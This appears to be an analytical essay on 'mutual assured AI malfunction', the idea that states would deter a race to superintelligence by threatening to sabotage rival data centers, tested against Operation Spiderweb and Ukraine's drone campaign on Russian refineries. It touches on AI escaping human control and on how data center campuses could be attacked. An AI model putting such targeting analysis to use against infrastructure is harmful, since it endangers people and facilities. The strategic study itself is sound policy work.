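# Long-Range Drones and Autonomous Strikes as Means of Sabotaging Data Centers

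## Why would a state threaten a rival's data centers?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that compete to build advanced AI. A state would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because it would expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, set out the idea in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power dared to strike first because the other could still strike back. The most violent sabotage the paper considers is a kinetic attack, meaning physical destruction with weapons, on the data centers where companies train AI models.

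Such attacks were hypothetical when the paper came out. In 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centers. These attacks were part of ordinary wars rather than a contest over AI, but they allow the proposal to be compared with real cases.

### From a rival's lead to a threat of sabotage

According to the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, rivals have a reason to step in before a state finishes building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because they are in danger whether or not the state keeps control of it. A state that keeps control can overpower its rivals, while a system that escapes control endangers everybody, including the state that built it.

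States routinely tolerate a rival's lead in submarines or fighter jets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, that a lead in AI would be much worse because superintelligence would speed up the invention of every later weapon. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than anyone could copy them. An effective missile defense, for example, could cancel the nuclear deterrent on which the other side's safety rests. Promises of good behavior would do little to reassure rivals. In their example, Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that the system was for peaceful use only.

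There is also the matter of speed. The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, and a gap of months doesn't sound like dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could become dominance through what they call an intelligence recursion: AI systems take over AI research entirely, each generation designs the next, and the state that gets there first pulls away. On most projections, they write, the step from recursion to superintelligence would take months to years, which leaves rivals time to act. (David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it might take days or weeks.)

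All of this is forecast, but a government can fear a rival's project without being sure that it will succeed. Governments have reason to take the possibility seriously, because the heads of the leading AI companies keep saying in public that AI will soon speed up AI research.

Fear gives a state a motive to threaten a rival's data centers, and Hendrycks and Khoja point to several weaknesses that give it the means. Frontier AI development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI labs protect their information poorly against a well-funded intelligence service. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Fixing any of these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on staying ahead.

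These are mostly reasons to think a state could reach and damage an AI project. The essay offers much less on whether the damage would stop the project or only disrupt it for a few weeks.

If sabotage is as easy as MAIM's proponents believe, the threat alone might be enough to deter a rival. A government considering spending tens of billions of dollars on a dash for superintelligence has to account for the chance that a rival will wreck the project near the end. If that chance is high enough, the dash is no longer worth making, at least in its most alarming form. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an act by making it likely to fail. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment, which means threatening retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and say that MAIM resembles American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program more than a nuclear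 standoff.

They also argue that MAIM does not depend on establishing who carried out or ordered an attack (attribution), a point that matters for drones. An attacker who wants to punish a rival has to make clear who is doing it and why, but one who only wants a project to fail can stay anonymous. They have the fairly modest hope that MAIM would hold off a destabilizing race for some years, until states can agree on limits and check each other's compliance. Critics dispute nearly every step of the argument, and Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* groups their objections and the replies under three claims.

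### The escalation ladder

Nobody proposes to open with a bombing. *Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible interventions on an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts from mild to severe, which runs roughly like this:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far it has come.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a model, which then turns out worse than its developers expected, and they may never learn why. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program.
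3. Overt cyberattacks. The attacker disrupts a data center or the power plants that supply it, and accepts that everyone will notice.
4. Kinetic attacks on the data centers or their power plants.

Above these the authors place wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

An escalation ladder is partly a way to communicate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that by escalating one step at a time, a state can show a rival that it is increasingly alarmed and prepared to go further. If the rival ignores each step and refuses to back down, the state learns something about the rival's intentions. Using escalation to communicate is in tension with the claim that attribution doesn't matter. Sabotage that looks like a software fault may slow a project, but it doesn't warn the rival, and a warning works only if the rival can tell roughly where it came from.

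*Superintelligence Strategy* treats kinetic attacks as a last resort that is probably unnecessary, because quieter methods should be enough. A cyberattack that ruins a training run costs money, but an explosion on another country's soil can kill people, and most governments would call it an act of war. The states most likely to lead in AI also have nuclear weapons. The paper therefore recommends that states agree in advance on the steps of escalation and that companies build data centers away from cities, so that an attack on one is less likely to grow into a general war.

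The threat of physical attack, the last resort, matters even when nobody carries it out. If a developer fixes its cybersecurity, vets its staff and keeps its secrets, milder measures such as espionage and cyberattacks give a rival very little, and only physical attack remains. How far MAIM can constrain a careful and determined developer depends a good deal on whether physical attack is a real possibility.

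*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses drones as part of keeping states competitive, which it treats separately from deterrence. It urges states to build drones at home because armies increasingly depend on them and a state at war cannot count on foreign suppliers. It presents this as a matter of ordinary military strength. The same industry could also supply the top of the escalation ladder, but this is an inference from reading the two parts of the paper together.

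### What there is to hit

A data center is one or more buildings full of computers, together with the equipment that powers and cools them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the largest AI sites through satellite images and building permits, counts buildings as one AI data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share an owner or operator, and run chips specialized for AI. One data center in its statistics can therefore be a whole campus, so damage to one building does not mean the whole site is lost.

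What the computers do matters as much as how many there are. A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips that work together to train one model. The chips constantly exchange results and behave almost like a single machine, so developers have strong reasons to put as many as possible in one place. However, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a data center need not be working on a single training run, and can instead run many jobs side by side or serve several users.

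Commercial cloud computing is laid out differently because its customers care most about keeping their services running. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides the world into regions, each with several availability zones. An availability zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, built to fail independently of the region's other zones. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones of a region lie up to about 100 km apart. This spacing keeps one accident from reaching them all while still allowing several zones to hold identical copies of data with delays of a few milliseconds. A bank that pays to run its services in several zones can keep operating if one of them fails.

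AWS lists power and water failures, cut cables, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods as events that should not disable two zones at once. The list does not include military attack. An attacker can choose to hit two zones on the same night, so the zones' independence may protect them less well against an enemy than against the accidents it was designed for. A training cluster is valuable because it has so many chips together, so no second zone can take over its work unless the owner has a comparable number free elsewhere.

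Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, as the largest data center. It estimates that the computing hardware there can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), while the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The site's processing capacity equals that of about 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. Sites of this size cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

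These are outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which gives a range of roughly 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2. In its November 2026 chart, Epoch AI put the site at only 946 MW and ranked it second, behind an Amazon campus in Indiana. Either more of the site has come into use since then or Epoch AI has revised its estimate.

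The growth is more certain than the exact sizes. In August 2024 the largest site that Epoch AI tracked had the compute of about 80,000 H100s. Little more than two years later, the largest has about eighteen times as much. Builders go from empty land to a working site in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest site now under construction should reach about 2,260 MW in 2028.

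Destroying one of these giant data centers would probably not stop AI development. Colossus 2 accounts for about 8 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts for computing hardware across the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, so losing it would be a disaster for its owner but would only modestly reduce the world's supply. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2. One site can't represent a country, and most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are American. Still, on the public evidence, the United States has put far more of its computing into very large, visible sites than China has, so a threat meant to be mutual may not affect both countries equally.

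### Long-range and short-range drones

News reports use "drone" for weapons that have little in common. A long-range one-way attack drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself when it hits. It can fly hundreds of kilometers, and some models can fly well over a thousand, so an attacker can launch it from home territory. Iran's Shahed series is the best-known example, and Ukraine has relied mainly on weapons of this class against Russian refineries.

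Short-range drones are often no bigger than a suitcase and carry far less explosive than long-range drones. They fly for only minutes, so somebody has to launch them near the target, as Ukraine did when it attacked Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025.

Long-range drones and drones launched near their target differ politically as well as technically. A drone that crosses a border can have come from only a few places. One that takes off a few kilometers from its target could in principle belong to a foreign state, a criminal group or a local extremist, so a state sponsor can deny responsibility plausibly enough to affect the response. But the sponsor then has to risk a secret operation inside another country. Data centers in the Gulf are within range of drones launched from Iran, whereas the large American sites are an ocean away from any rival's home territory. Success with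 long-range drones in the Gulf is therefore weak evidence that they would work against American sites.

Autonomy is a weapon's ability to navigate or select its aim point without a live human operator, and it is separate from range. A remotely controlled drone needs a working connection and a pilot who watches its video and steers. Autonomy comes in degrees. A drone that flies itself to a location fixed before launch navigates autonomously but does not select its target. A drone with software that picks out a target from a camera image is much more autonomous. This distinction matters less for attacks on buildings than headlines about AI weapons suggest, because a data center stays in one place. For a strategist, autonomy mainly changes the scale of a possible attack, because the attacker no longer needs one pilot for each drone in the air.

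### What a usable threat needs

*Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, says deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish whoever crosses it. A threat to strike data centers therefore works only if the attacker can do lasting damage and is willing to act, and the rival believes both.

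The hardest part of the first of these is making the damage last. A fire that closes one hall for a month is expensive, but it deters a race to superintelligence only if a month matters in that race. The damage has to be judged against the lead the attacker wants to erase and the time the industry needs to build a new site, which can be under two years.

A state's willingness to strike is harder to observe than its ability to do so. It may have thousands of suitable drones and still never use one against a nuclear-armed rival over a danger that its own experts disagree about. The more openly it strikes, the greater the retaliation it has to expect, so deniability appeals to a would-be saboteur.

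Whether a rival believes a threat depends partly on how clearly the threat is defined. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, and add that deterrence can work even when red lines are blurred. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying where the threshold lies, and no rival seems willing to test it. But a large, long-established nuclear arsenal backs that hint. A government that has seen news footage of refineries burning after drone strikes can accept that drones work and still doubt that anyone would use them against a data center on its own soil.

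## What did Operation Spiderweb achieve?

On June 1, 2025, small drones took off from trucks parked near Russian air bases and attacked the long-range bombers that Russia uses to fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) ran the operation and claimed it at once. The agency had prepared for more than a year and a half, according to its *SSU carries out historic special operation in russia’s rear*. Operation Spiderweb is the best evidence so far that a state can strike deep inside a large and heavily defended country with small weapons, but it is weaker evidence about how much such a strike can destroy.

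The SBU named four bases as targets. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, puts Dyagilevo about 470 km from Ukraine, Ivanovo about 700 km, Olenya in the Arctic about 1,900 km, and Belaya in Siberia more than 4,000 km. The drones flew only the last short stretch. The defense intelligence company Janes, in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), adds a fifth target, Ukrainka in the Russian Far East, where the attack failed because the munitions exploded on the way to the base.

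Operation Spiderweb took a year and a half to prepare and achieved complete surprise, but it produced confirmed losses at only two of the five bases it targeted. Ukraine says it used 117 drones. All the aircraft known to be destroyed were at Belaya or Olenya, according to *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025), published by the Arms Control Association. Russia's defense ministry admitted that aircraft had caught fire in those two regions and said it had repelled attacks elsewhere.

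### Forty-one aircraft or twelve?

The SBU claimed hits on 41 aircraft. Three days later President Volodymyr Zelensky said half of these were beyond repair, according to Meduza (2025). American officials gave Reuters much lower numbers (South China Morning Post, *Ukraine damaged fewer Russian warplanes in drone attack than claimed*). Janes compared satellite images from before and after the attack and matched them with video from the drones. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, an annual estimate by the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), also used satellite images but counted only bombers.

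| Source of the count | Hit or damaged, but not destroyed | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine, first statement | 41 hit in all | no figure |
| Zelensky, June 4, 2025 | about half of the 41 | about half of the 41 |
| US officials, June 4, 2025 | up to about 10 | about 10 |
| Janes, June 12, 2025 | 2 damaged, 8 possibly damaged | 12 |
| Kristensen and colleagues, 2026, bombers only | 1 reportedly damaged | 11 |

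Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a hit. A drone that reaches an aircraft has hit it, even if the warhead fails or only tears a hole in the skin. At Olenya, video shows drones landing on two Tu-22M3 bombers, but Janes lists both as only possibly damaged. Satellite images tend to undercount damage, because a burnt-out bomber is easy to see from above while a punctured wing or ruined electronics may not show. Counts from images are therefore closer to a minimum. Even with every doubtful case included, however, Janes reaches only 22 aircraft, little more than half of the SBU's total.

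The SBU's claims have also grown stronger. It first said that aircraft had been hit. On June 4, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Security Service posts video of Operation Spider's Web* (2025), it said many were beyond repair and others would need years of work. The SBU's later retrospective, *June 1, 2025*, says all 41 were destroyed, including some Tu-160s, Russia's newest heavy bombers. Liang found no sign of a destroyed Tu-160 in satellite images or video.

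The percentages differ for similar reasons. The SBU said it had hit 34 percent of the cruise missile carriers at Russia's main airfields. *‘Spider’s Web’ Warning* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, put the loss at around 10 percent of the bomber fleet. The lower number fits the public evidence better. Estimates collected by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) give Russia between 60 and 73 heavy bombers (Tu-95MS and Tu-160) at the beginning of 2025, and the seven Tu-95s confirmed destroyed are 10 to 12 percent of that. The other confirmed losses are four medium-range Tu-22M3 bombers and one transport plane.

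### Cheap drones and irreplaceable bombers

CSIS puts the price of each drone at $600 to $1,000, so all 117 cost at most about $117,000. The SBU values the 41 aircraft it claims to have hit at more than $7 billion. Comparing these figures makes the operation look better than it was, because the $7 billion includes A-50 radar planes, worth about $350 million each, whose destruction nobody outside Ukraine has confirmed. The Insider reported that it could not verify the total.

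The price of the drones also leaves out nearly everything that made the attack possible: a year and a half of work by an intelligence service, the vehicles, and a team that had to get out of Russia before the drones took off. The think tank CEPA attributes the success to planning and deception more than to advanced hardware. A group with $117,000 could buy the drones but probably couldn't repeat the operation.

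The loss was serious mainly because Russia no longer builds the types of bomber it lost. It stopped building the Tu-22 family in 1993, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia started war with 41 Tu-22M3 irreplaceable bombers*, and the Tu-95 is out of production too. Russia still makes the Tu-160, but Kristensen and colleagues report that by early January 2026 its armed forces had received only two of the four due in 2025. At two a year, Russia would need three and a half years to replace the seven lost Tu-95s with Tu-160s, which were supposed to enlarge and modernize the fleet rather than replace losses.

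### How much the drones did by themselves

Ukraine described a smaller role for AI in Spiderweb than did many early accounts, which called it an AI attack. Zelensky said that the operation had as many operators as drones. According to the SBU, some drones lost their signal in flight and then used AI to continue along a preplanned route, and their warheads went off when they reached a designated target. In this account, autonomous navigation was a backup, and the SBU did not say that the drones chose their own targets.

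Some commentators inferred that AI helped guide the drones. Two days after the attack, *Day 1196 of the war* (2025), from the Polish research institute OSW, described the drones as having an AI-based guidance system. Based on reports about how Ukraine prepared, CSIS thinks AI probably helped pilots aim, but it acknowledges that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike. CEPA considers AI guidance in the last moments possible but knows of no direct evidence for it. The Cipher Brief wrote that the operation still relied heavily on human direction.

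Ukraine needed about as many pilots as drones for Spiderweb, so the operation did not show that autonomy can remove the need for one pilot per drone, which may be its main value to a strategist. A future attacker might need fewer pilots than drones, but the evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere.

### Russia's response

Russia responded first by moving its aircraft. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that dozens of bombers had gone to bases farther from Ukraine, and that all the Tu-160s at Belaya and Olenya left in early June. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute in London read the moves as an attempt to reduce the risk of more drone attacks. According to Kristensen and colleagues, most of the Tu-95s have since appeared at Ukrainka, while the Tu-160s are spread across several bases. Ukraine tried and failed to hit Ukrainka on June 1, so Russia seems to have judged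 that every base was within reach but some were harder to attack.

Russia took longer to build shelters. Satellite images from July 2025 showed 22 bunkers or concrete shelters and eight hangar-like structures at Khalino, an air base in the Kursk region, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Builds Protective Bunkers at Airbases After Ukraine's 'Spider's Web' Drone Strikes* (2025). But in an image from June 20, 2026, more than a year after the attack, TWZ found the first shelters large enough for heavy bombers still under construction at Engels, one of the main bomber bases.

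Stopping the trucks is harder than protecting parked planes. Police can search vehicles near an air base, but the Spiderweb trucks looked like ordinary freight and traveled on public roads across a huge country. Searching all such traffic would slow the economy every day to prevent an attack that might never come. CEPA expected the tighter internal security that followed to strain Russian logistics.

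Russia also retaliated. President Vladimir Putin told President Donald Trump that Moscow would have to respond, and within days Russia launched record numbers of drones and missiles at Ukraine, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why U.S. should be worried about Ukrainian attack on Russian warplanes* (2025). Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for more than three years by then, so it is hard to say how much of this was a response to Spiderweb. American officials feared that the attack would harden Russia's position in peace talks, but CEPA judged that the position hadn't changed.

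Russia retaliated with conventional weapons, even though Ukraine had attacked part of its nuclear forces. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use in response to attacks on critical military infrastructure if the damage would disrupt its nuclear response. The loss of seven bombers did not come near to doing that, since land-based and submarine-launched missiles carry most of Russia's deployed strategic warheads. This might reassure supporters of MAIM, because a data center is a less alarming target than a nuclear bomber. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, whereas a strike between states at peace could start one.

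### Russian bombers in 2026

Ukrainian sources describe lasting harm, though not always on strong evidence. In January 2026 an unnamed source who cited Western intelligence said that Russia had not recovered its bomber force, according to UNN's *Russia still cannot restore its military potential after the "Web" special operation*. In June 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express estimated that Russia had only nine or ten working Tu-22M3s out of 41 on paper. Euromaidan Press, which reported the estimate, notes that it covers losses from all causes since 2022, including crashes. The estimate also relies on a Ukrainian claim that Spiderweb destroyed 12 Tu-22M3s, whereas satellite images show four.

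Russian bombers kept attacking after Operation Spiderweb. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run* reports that in November 2026 the Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said Russia was still moving its bombers around to protect them. He added that they could fly back to European Russia within half a day and prepare the next strike there. Ukrinform's *Russia expands Engels-2 air base* describes work on twelve new parking stands at the base from which Russia launches mass attacks, which suggests that Russia plans to keep using its bombers.

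Only about a third of the Tu-160 fleet took part in strikes on Ukraine in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media, but several aircraft were in storage or at the factory, so Spiderweb may not be the reason. Ukraine has also used other means to knock out two more Tu-95s within six weeks in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers*.

Spiderweb permanently cost Russia about a tenth of its heavy bombers and made the rest harder to use. Longer flights and fewer airframes mean more wear on each aircraft, and CEPA expected this effect to grow over time. The operation did not stop the missile attacks, whereas MAIM requires sabotage to stop a project.

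### Bombers and data centers as targets

Two lessons apply fairly directly to data centers. Belaya's distance from Ukraine, more than 4,000 km, didn't protect it once the attacker could launch from nearby. A data center in the middle of the United States or China is no safer merely because of where it is. Russia also failed to notice the preparations for a year and a half, even though it was at war and had good reason to look for Ukrainian agents. A country at peace might well do no better. CNAS warned that the American military is unprepared for small drones, and Liang reports that the US Air Force chief of staff, General David Allvin, raised the same worry the day after the attack. Companies that run data centers have much less experience with armed attack than an air force does.

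The long preparation also limits an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja expect superintelligence within months to years of AI taking over AI research. If they are right, a state that began preparing a similar operation only at that point might finish too late. To be ready in time, it would have to put people and weapons in place earlier, in peacetime, possibly near sites still under construction, and risk discovery the whole time.

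Secrecy also makes deterrence harder. Spiderweb succeeded because Russia didn't know about it, but a threat deters a rival only if the rival knows about it and believes it. A state could point to Spiderweb as proof of what drones can do in general, but if it revealed anything specific about its own preparations, the rival would look for them. Ukraine didn't have this problem because it wanted to destroy bombers rather than deter anyone from using them. Because it was already at war, it could also claim the attack openly, which a saboteur in peacetime might not want to do.

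The physical comparison is much weaker. A parked bomber is a light structure that may be full of fuel, so a small warhead can start a fire that destroys it. The same warhead would damage a small part of one building on a large computing campus. Even against aircraft, Ukraine used roughly ten drones for each plane it is known to have destroyed. Spiderweb does not show that drones of this size could put a whole campus out of action.

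Spiderweb could also succeed without hitting every target. Ukraine targeted five bases, and any bomber it destroyed was a gain. A state that wants to stop one particular AI project has to succeed at the site where that project runs, or at every site if there are several. Confirmed losses at two of the five bases were enough to make Spiderweb a major success for Ukraine, but a saboteur with the same success rate would probably fail to stop the project.

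Russia lost a small share of its bomber fleet, but the losses were permanent. The owner of a destroyed data center campus would lose tens of billions of dollars at once but could rebuild in under two years if chips and power equipment were available. Until then, the damage might be more disruptive than losing the same share of a bomber fleet. Surviving bombers can still fire their missiles, but the chips in a training cluster work together, so losing some can interrupt the work of all of them until engineers restart it on the remaining chips.

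Finally, Russia's quickest defense was to fly its bombers elsewhere, but a data center cannot be moved. An attacker who fails the first time knows where to find it again, although the owner also knows exactly which place to guard. Ukraine's many attacks on Russia's oil refineries, which are also large and immobile, are a better test of the threat to data centers than a single raid on parked aircraft.

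## What did Ukraine's drone campaign do to Russian refineries?

Ukraine has been attacking Russia's oil refineries since early 2024. Until 2026, Russia repaired most of the damage within weeks and lost little output. In September 2026, the International Energy Agency forecast that Russia would refine about 4 million barrels of crude a day over the next 18 months. That is 30 percent less than before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to The Daily Beast's *Humiliated Putin’s Nightmare Deepens After ‘Overwhelming’ Attacks*.

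### The campaign from 2024 to 2026

Ukraine attacked more than fifteen refineries between January and early April 2024. *How Serious Are Ukrainian Drone Attacks for Russia?* (Vakulenko, 2024) estimated that the attacks cut Russia's gasoline production by about 15 percent. Vakulenko, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, also estimated that 40 percent of Russian refining was beyond the range of Ukraine's drones. The plants in the Urals and Siberia alone could have met Russia's need for diesel.

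Ukraine attacked Russian refineries in two waves in 2025, one at the start of the year and a much bigger one from August. By November it had struck at least 17 major refineries, and its drones had flown as far as 2,000 km into Russia, according to a Reuters report (*Russia using spare capacity to counter drone strikes*, Business Day, 2025). The IEA expected the damage to hold down Russian refining until at least mid-2026 (*IEA Sees Drone Strikes Suppressing Russia Refinery Runs to Mid-2026*, Rigzone), but refining rebounded sharply in December (IEA, *Oil Market Report*, 2026).

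Ukraine paused the campaign in January 2026 and resumed it in mid-March, at first mostly against oil ports. It then turned back to refineries, attacking them 26 times in April and May, according to *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* (Vakulenko, 2026). In June drones twice got through the heavy air defenses around Moscow and hit the city's refinery. Bloomberg counted at least 22 refinery strikes in August, the highest monthly total of the war, as the Ukrainian outlet NV reported in *Через українські удари РФ може залишитися без 30% нафтопереробки на півтора року* (2026).

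After a short lull in October, Ukraine attacked almost every day. By mid-November it had disrupted or halted work at 15 of Russia's 35 major refineries, two industry sources told Reuters (MarineLink, *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Halve Russian Oil Refining in November*). One reported target was Omsk, Russia's largest refinery, about 2,500 km from the Ukrainian border (24.kg, *Переработка нефти в РФ сократилась на 30 процентов*, 2026). Omsk is in Siberia, which was no longer the safe reserve it had seemed in 2024. On December 3, Ukraine's General Staff claimed to have hit a large refinery in Tatarstan, 1,000 km from the front (Rannou, *Ukraine strikes major Russian oil refinery in Tatarstan, General Staff says*, 2026).

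### Capacity hit, capacity idle and output lost

News reports often count the full capacity of every refinery that drones hit as lost, even when only part of a refinery is damaged and the rest keeps running. Idle capacity is the share of refining equipment out of use at a given time, for whatever reason. Lost output is the fall in the amount of oil Russia refines, and of these three measures it matters most to drivers, the army and the treasury.

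The gap between these measures was widest in the autumn of 2025. The 16 refineries that Ukraine attacked in August and September had 38 percent of Russia's refining capacity, and some news outlets reported that Russia had lost all of it. Vakulenko (2025), in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia’s Oil Refining Capacity?*, called this the upper limit of the possible damage. Reuters calculated that 20 percent of capacity was idle at the worst point, including plants closed for planned maintenance. Russia refined only 6 percent less oil than a year earlier.

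The same confusion came back in November 2026. The 30 percent in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian strikes cut Russia's oil refining capacity by 30%, Reuters reports* is the combined capacity of nine affected plants, some of which may have kept working in part. A few days later President Zelensky said that Ukraine had put more than 55 percent of Russia's refining capacity out of service. No independent estimate confirms this, according to Infobae's *Ucrania atacó con drones una refinería del sur de Rusia* (2026). Reuters' sources put the combined capacity of all the plants affected since late October at 54 percent of Russia's total, so Zelensky may have counted every damaged plant as closed.

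The size of the reported drop also depends on the starting date. Reuters' sources said refining had fallen 45 percent since late October, to about 3 million barrels a day. But late October was an unusually good time for Russian refineries because Ukraine had just eased its attacks for two weeks. The same sources put November's average only 5 to 10 percent below September and October.

The IEA and industry sources estimated that roughly 33 to 40 percent of Russian refining capacity was idle in the second quarter of 2026, while a Ukrainian analyst claimed that half was (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine burned half of Russia’s oil refining* (2026)). The IEA put June refinery output at 3.8 million barrels a day, about 30 percent below June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Refining Falls to a 20-Year Low* (2026).

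| Period | Capacity of the plants hit | Capacity idle | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2024 | no estimate | no estimate | about 15% of gasoline (Vakulenko) |
| August to October 2025 | 38%, August and September only (Vakulenko) | 20% at the peak, including maintenance (Business Day) | 6% from a year earlier (Business Day) |
| April to June 2026 | no estimate | 33–40% (Euromaidan Press) | up to 13% in April and May from late March (Vakulenko); about 30% in June from a year earlier (EconoTimes) |
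| November 2026 | 54% (MarineLink) | no estimate | 45% from late October to mid-November; 5–10% for the monthly average from September and October (MarineLink) |

These figures are all estimates because Russia no longer publishes its refining data, but independent estimates for late 2026 are fairly close to each other. Michael Bohnert, a researcher at RAND, estimated that Russia was refining about 3.7 million barrels a day in mid-November, down from 5.5 million before the war, according to Antena 3's *Principalele trei rafinării care aprovizionează Moscova și-au oprit activitatea* (2026). That drop of about a third is slightly worse than the IEA forecast.

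### Why Russia coped in 2025

Russian refineries had a nominal capacity of about 6.6 million barrels a day but processed about 5.4 million in the autumn of 2024, leaving 1.2 million spare. A year later, attacks and maintenance idled 20 percent of capacity, or about 1.3 million barrels a day. The spare capacity could in principle have made up for nearly all of that, but output fell by 300,000 barrels a day, partly because some of the idle equipment is old and probably unusable.

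Most refineries kept running at least some of their equipment after an attack, and repair crews usually had the rest working within weeks. Russia also had fuel exports it could cut. It made 16 percent more gasoline than it needed at home and almost twice as much diesel, Vakulenko noted, so it could lose a good deal of output before its own drivers and soldiers went short.

The campaign seemed to achieve little for a long time and then did a lot of harm quite quickly because spare capacity absorbs the first losses. Once it has run out, nearly every further loss of capacity reduces output. With 33 to 40 percent of capacity idle, Russia would have had 4.0 to 4.4 million barrels a day of capacity left, and the IEA's estimate for June 2026 is a little below that range.

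### Volgograd and Slavyansk

Drones hit the Volgograd refinery on August 13 and 14, 2025. It was fully back in operation by August 25, and Ukraine hit it twice more in September. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Strike All Primary Refining Units at Russia’s Sixth-Largest Oil Refinery* (2026) dates the latest fire there to November 12, 2026. RAND's data from about that time show the plant running at half its capacity, a serious loss but much smaller than Militarnyi's headline suggests.

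The refinery at Slavyansk-on-Kuban in southern Russia was shut for much longer than the one at Volgograd, which had recovered in eleven days in 2025. Ukraine hit Slavyansk on December 17, 2025, again in June 2026, and again on September 13, when the damage stopped production. The refinery was still shut and under repair more than ten weeks later, on November 26, when another drone attack started large fires, caused an oil spill and undid some of the repairs. The owner confirmed serious damage, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine claims strike that damaged Russian oil refinery* (2026).

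The plants and the damage differ, so the comparison is loose, but other evidence also suggests that repairs have slowed. In *How Ukraine’s Campaign Against Refineries Is Reshaping Russia’s War Economy*, Partsvania (2026) writes that repairs that used to take weeks can now take months. Western companies helped modernize most Russian refineries over the past 30 years, and sanctions now stop them from supplying parts. Russian firms buy substitutes from China or make their own, but the IEA estimates that replacing some of the more complex equipment takes six to eight months. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed banning European companies from repairing Russian refineries at all.

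Repeated attacks also wear out equipment that no drone has touched. Each emergency shutdown and restart cools and reheats machinery that normally runs hot, and hurried repairs leave it weaker. Ukraine had attacked the Ryazan refinery fifteen times by June 2026, and Vakulenko wrote that no outsider knows how close such plants are to failing altogether. In *Running on empty*, Voloshin (2026) judged in August that repairs were falling behind new damage, and that even in the best case Russia would refine 10 to 15 percent less than in 2020–2024.

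Russia can still recover, though. Figures from Reuters' sources imply that refining in late October 2026, after just two weeks of lighter attacks, was well above the average for September and October. Something similar happened at the end of 2025. Much of the loss in 2026 therefore seems to depend on Ukraine continuing to attack, and the IEA's forecast of 18 lean months probably does too.

### Shortages, prices and the war

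The campaign affected ordinary Russians. On June 19, 2026, fuel supply problems were reported in 25 regions. Within weeks Partsvania counted 83, though he may have used a looser definition. Local authorities limited how much gasoline each person could buy. In the second half of June the average gasoline price rose by 3.0 percent in one week and 1.6 percent in another. Reuters reported in *Russia's gasoline output 'drops to 70% of domestic demand' late in August* (Gulf Times, 2026) that by the end of August Russian refineries were making only about 70 percent of the gasoline the country consumed.

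To keep fuel at home, the Russian government banned gasoline exports from April to the end of July, according to bne IntelliNews' *How effective are Ukraine’s drone strikes at destroying Russian refinery production?*. It also let companies sell lower-grade gasoline. Exports of refined products in August were little more than half their level a year earlier, according to IEA data in Kommersant's *МЭА*. Although Russia is one of the world's largest oil producers, gasoline from Egypt went on sale in St. Petersburg in September, as UA.News reported in *Siły obronne od początku roku zniszczyły 20 największych rafinerii w Rosji* (2026).

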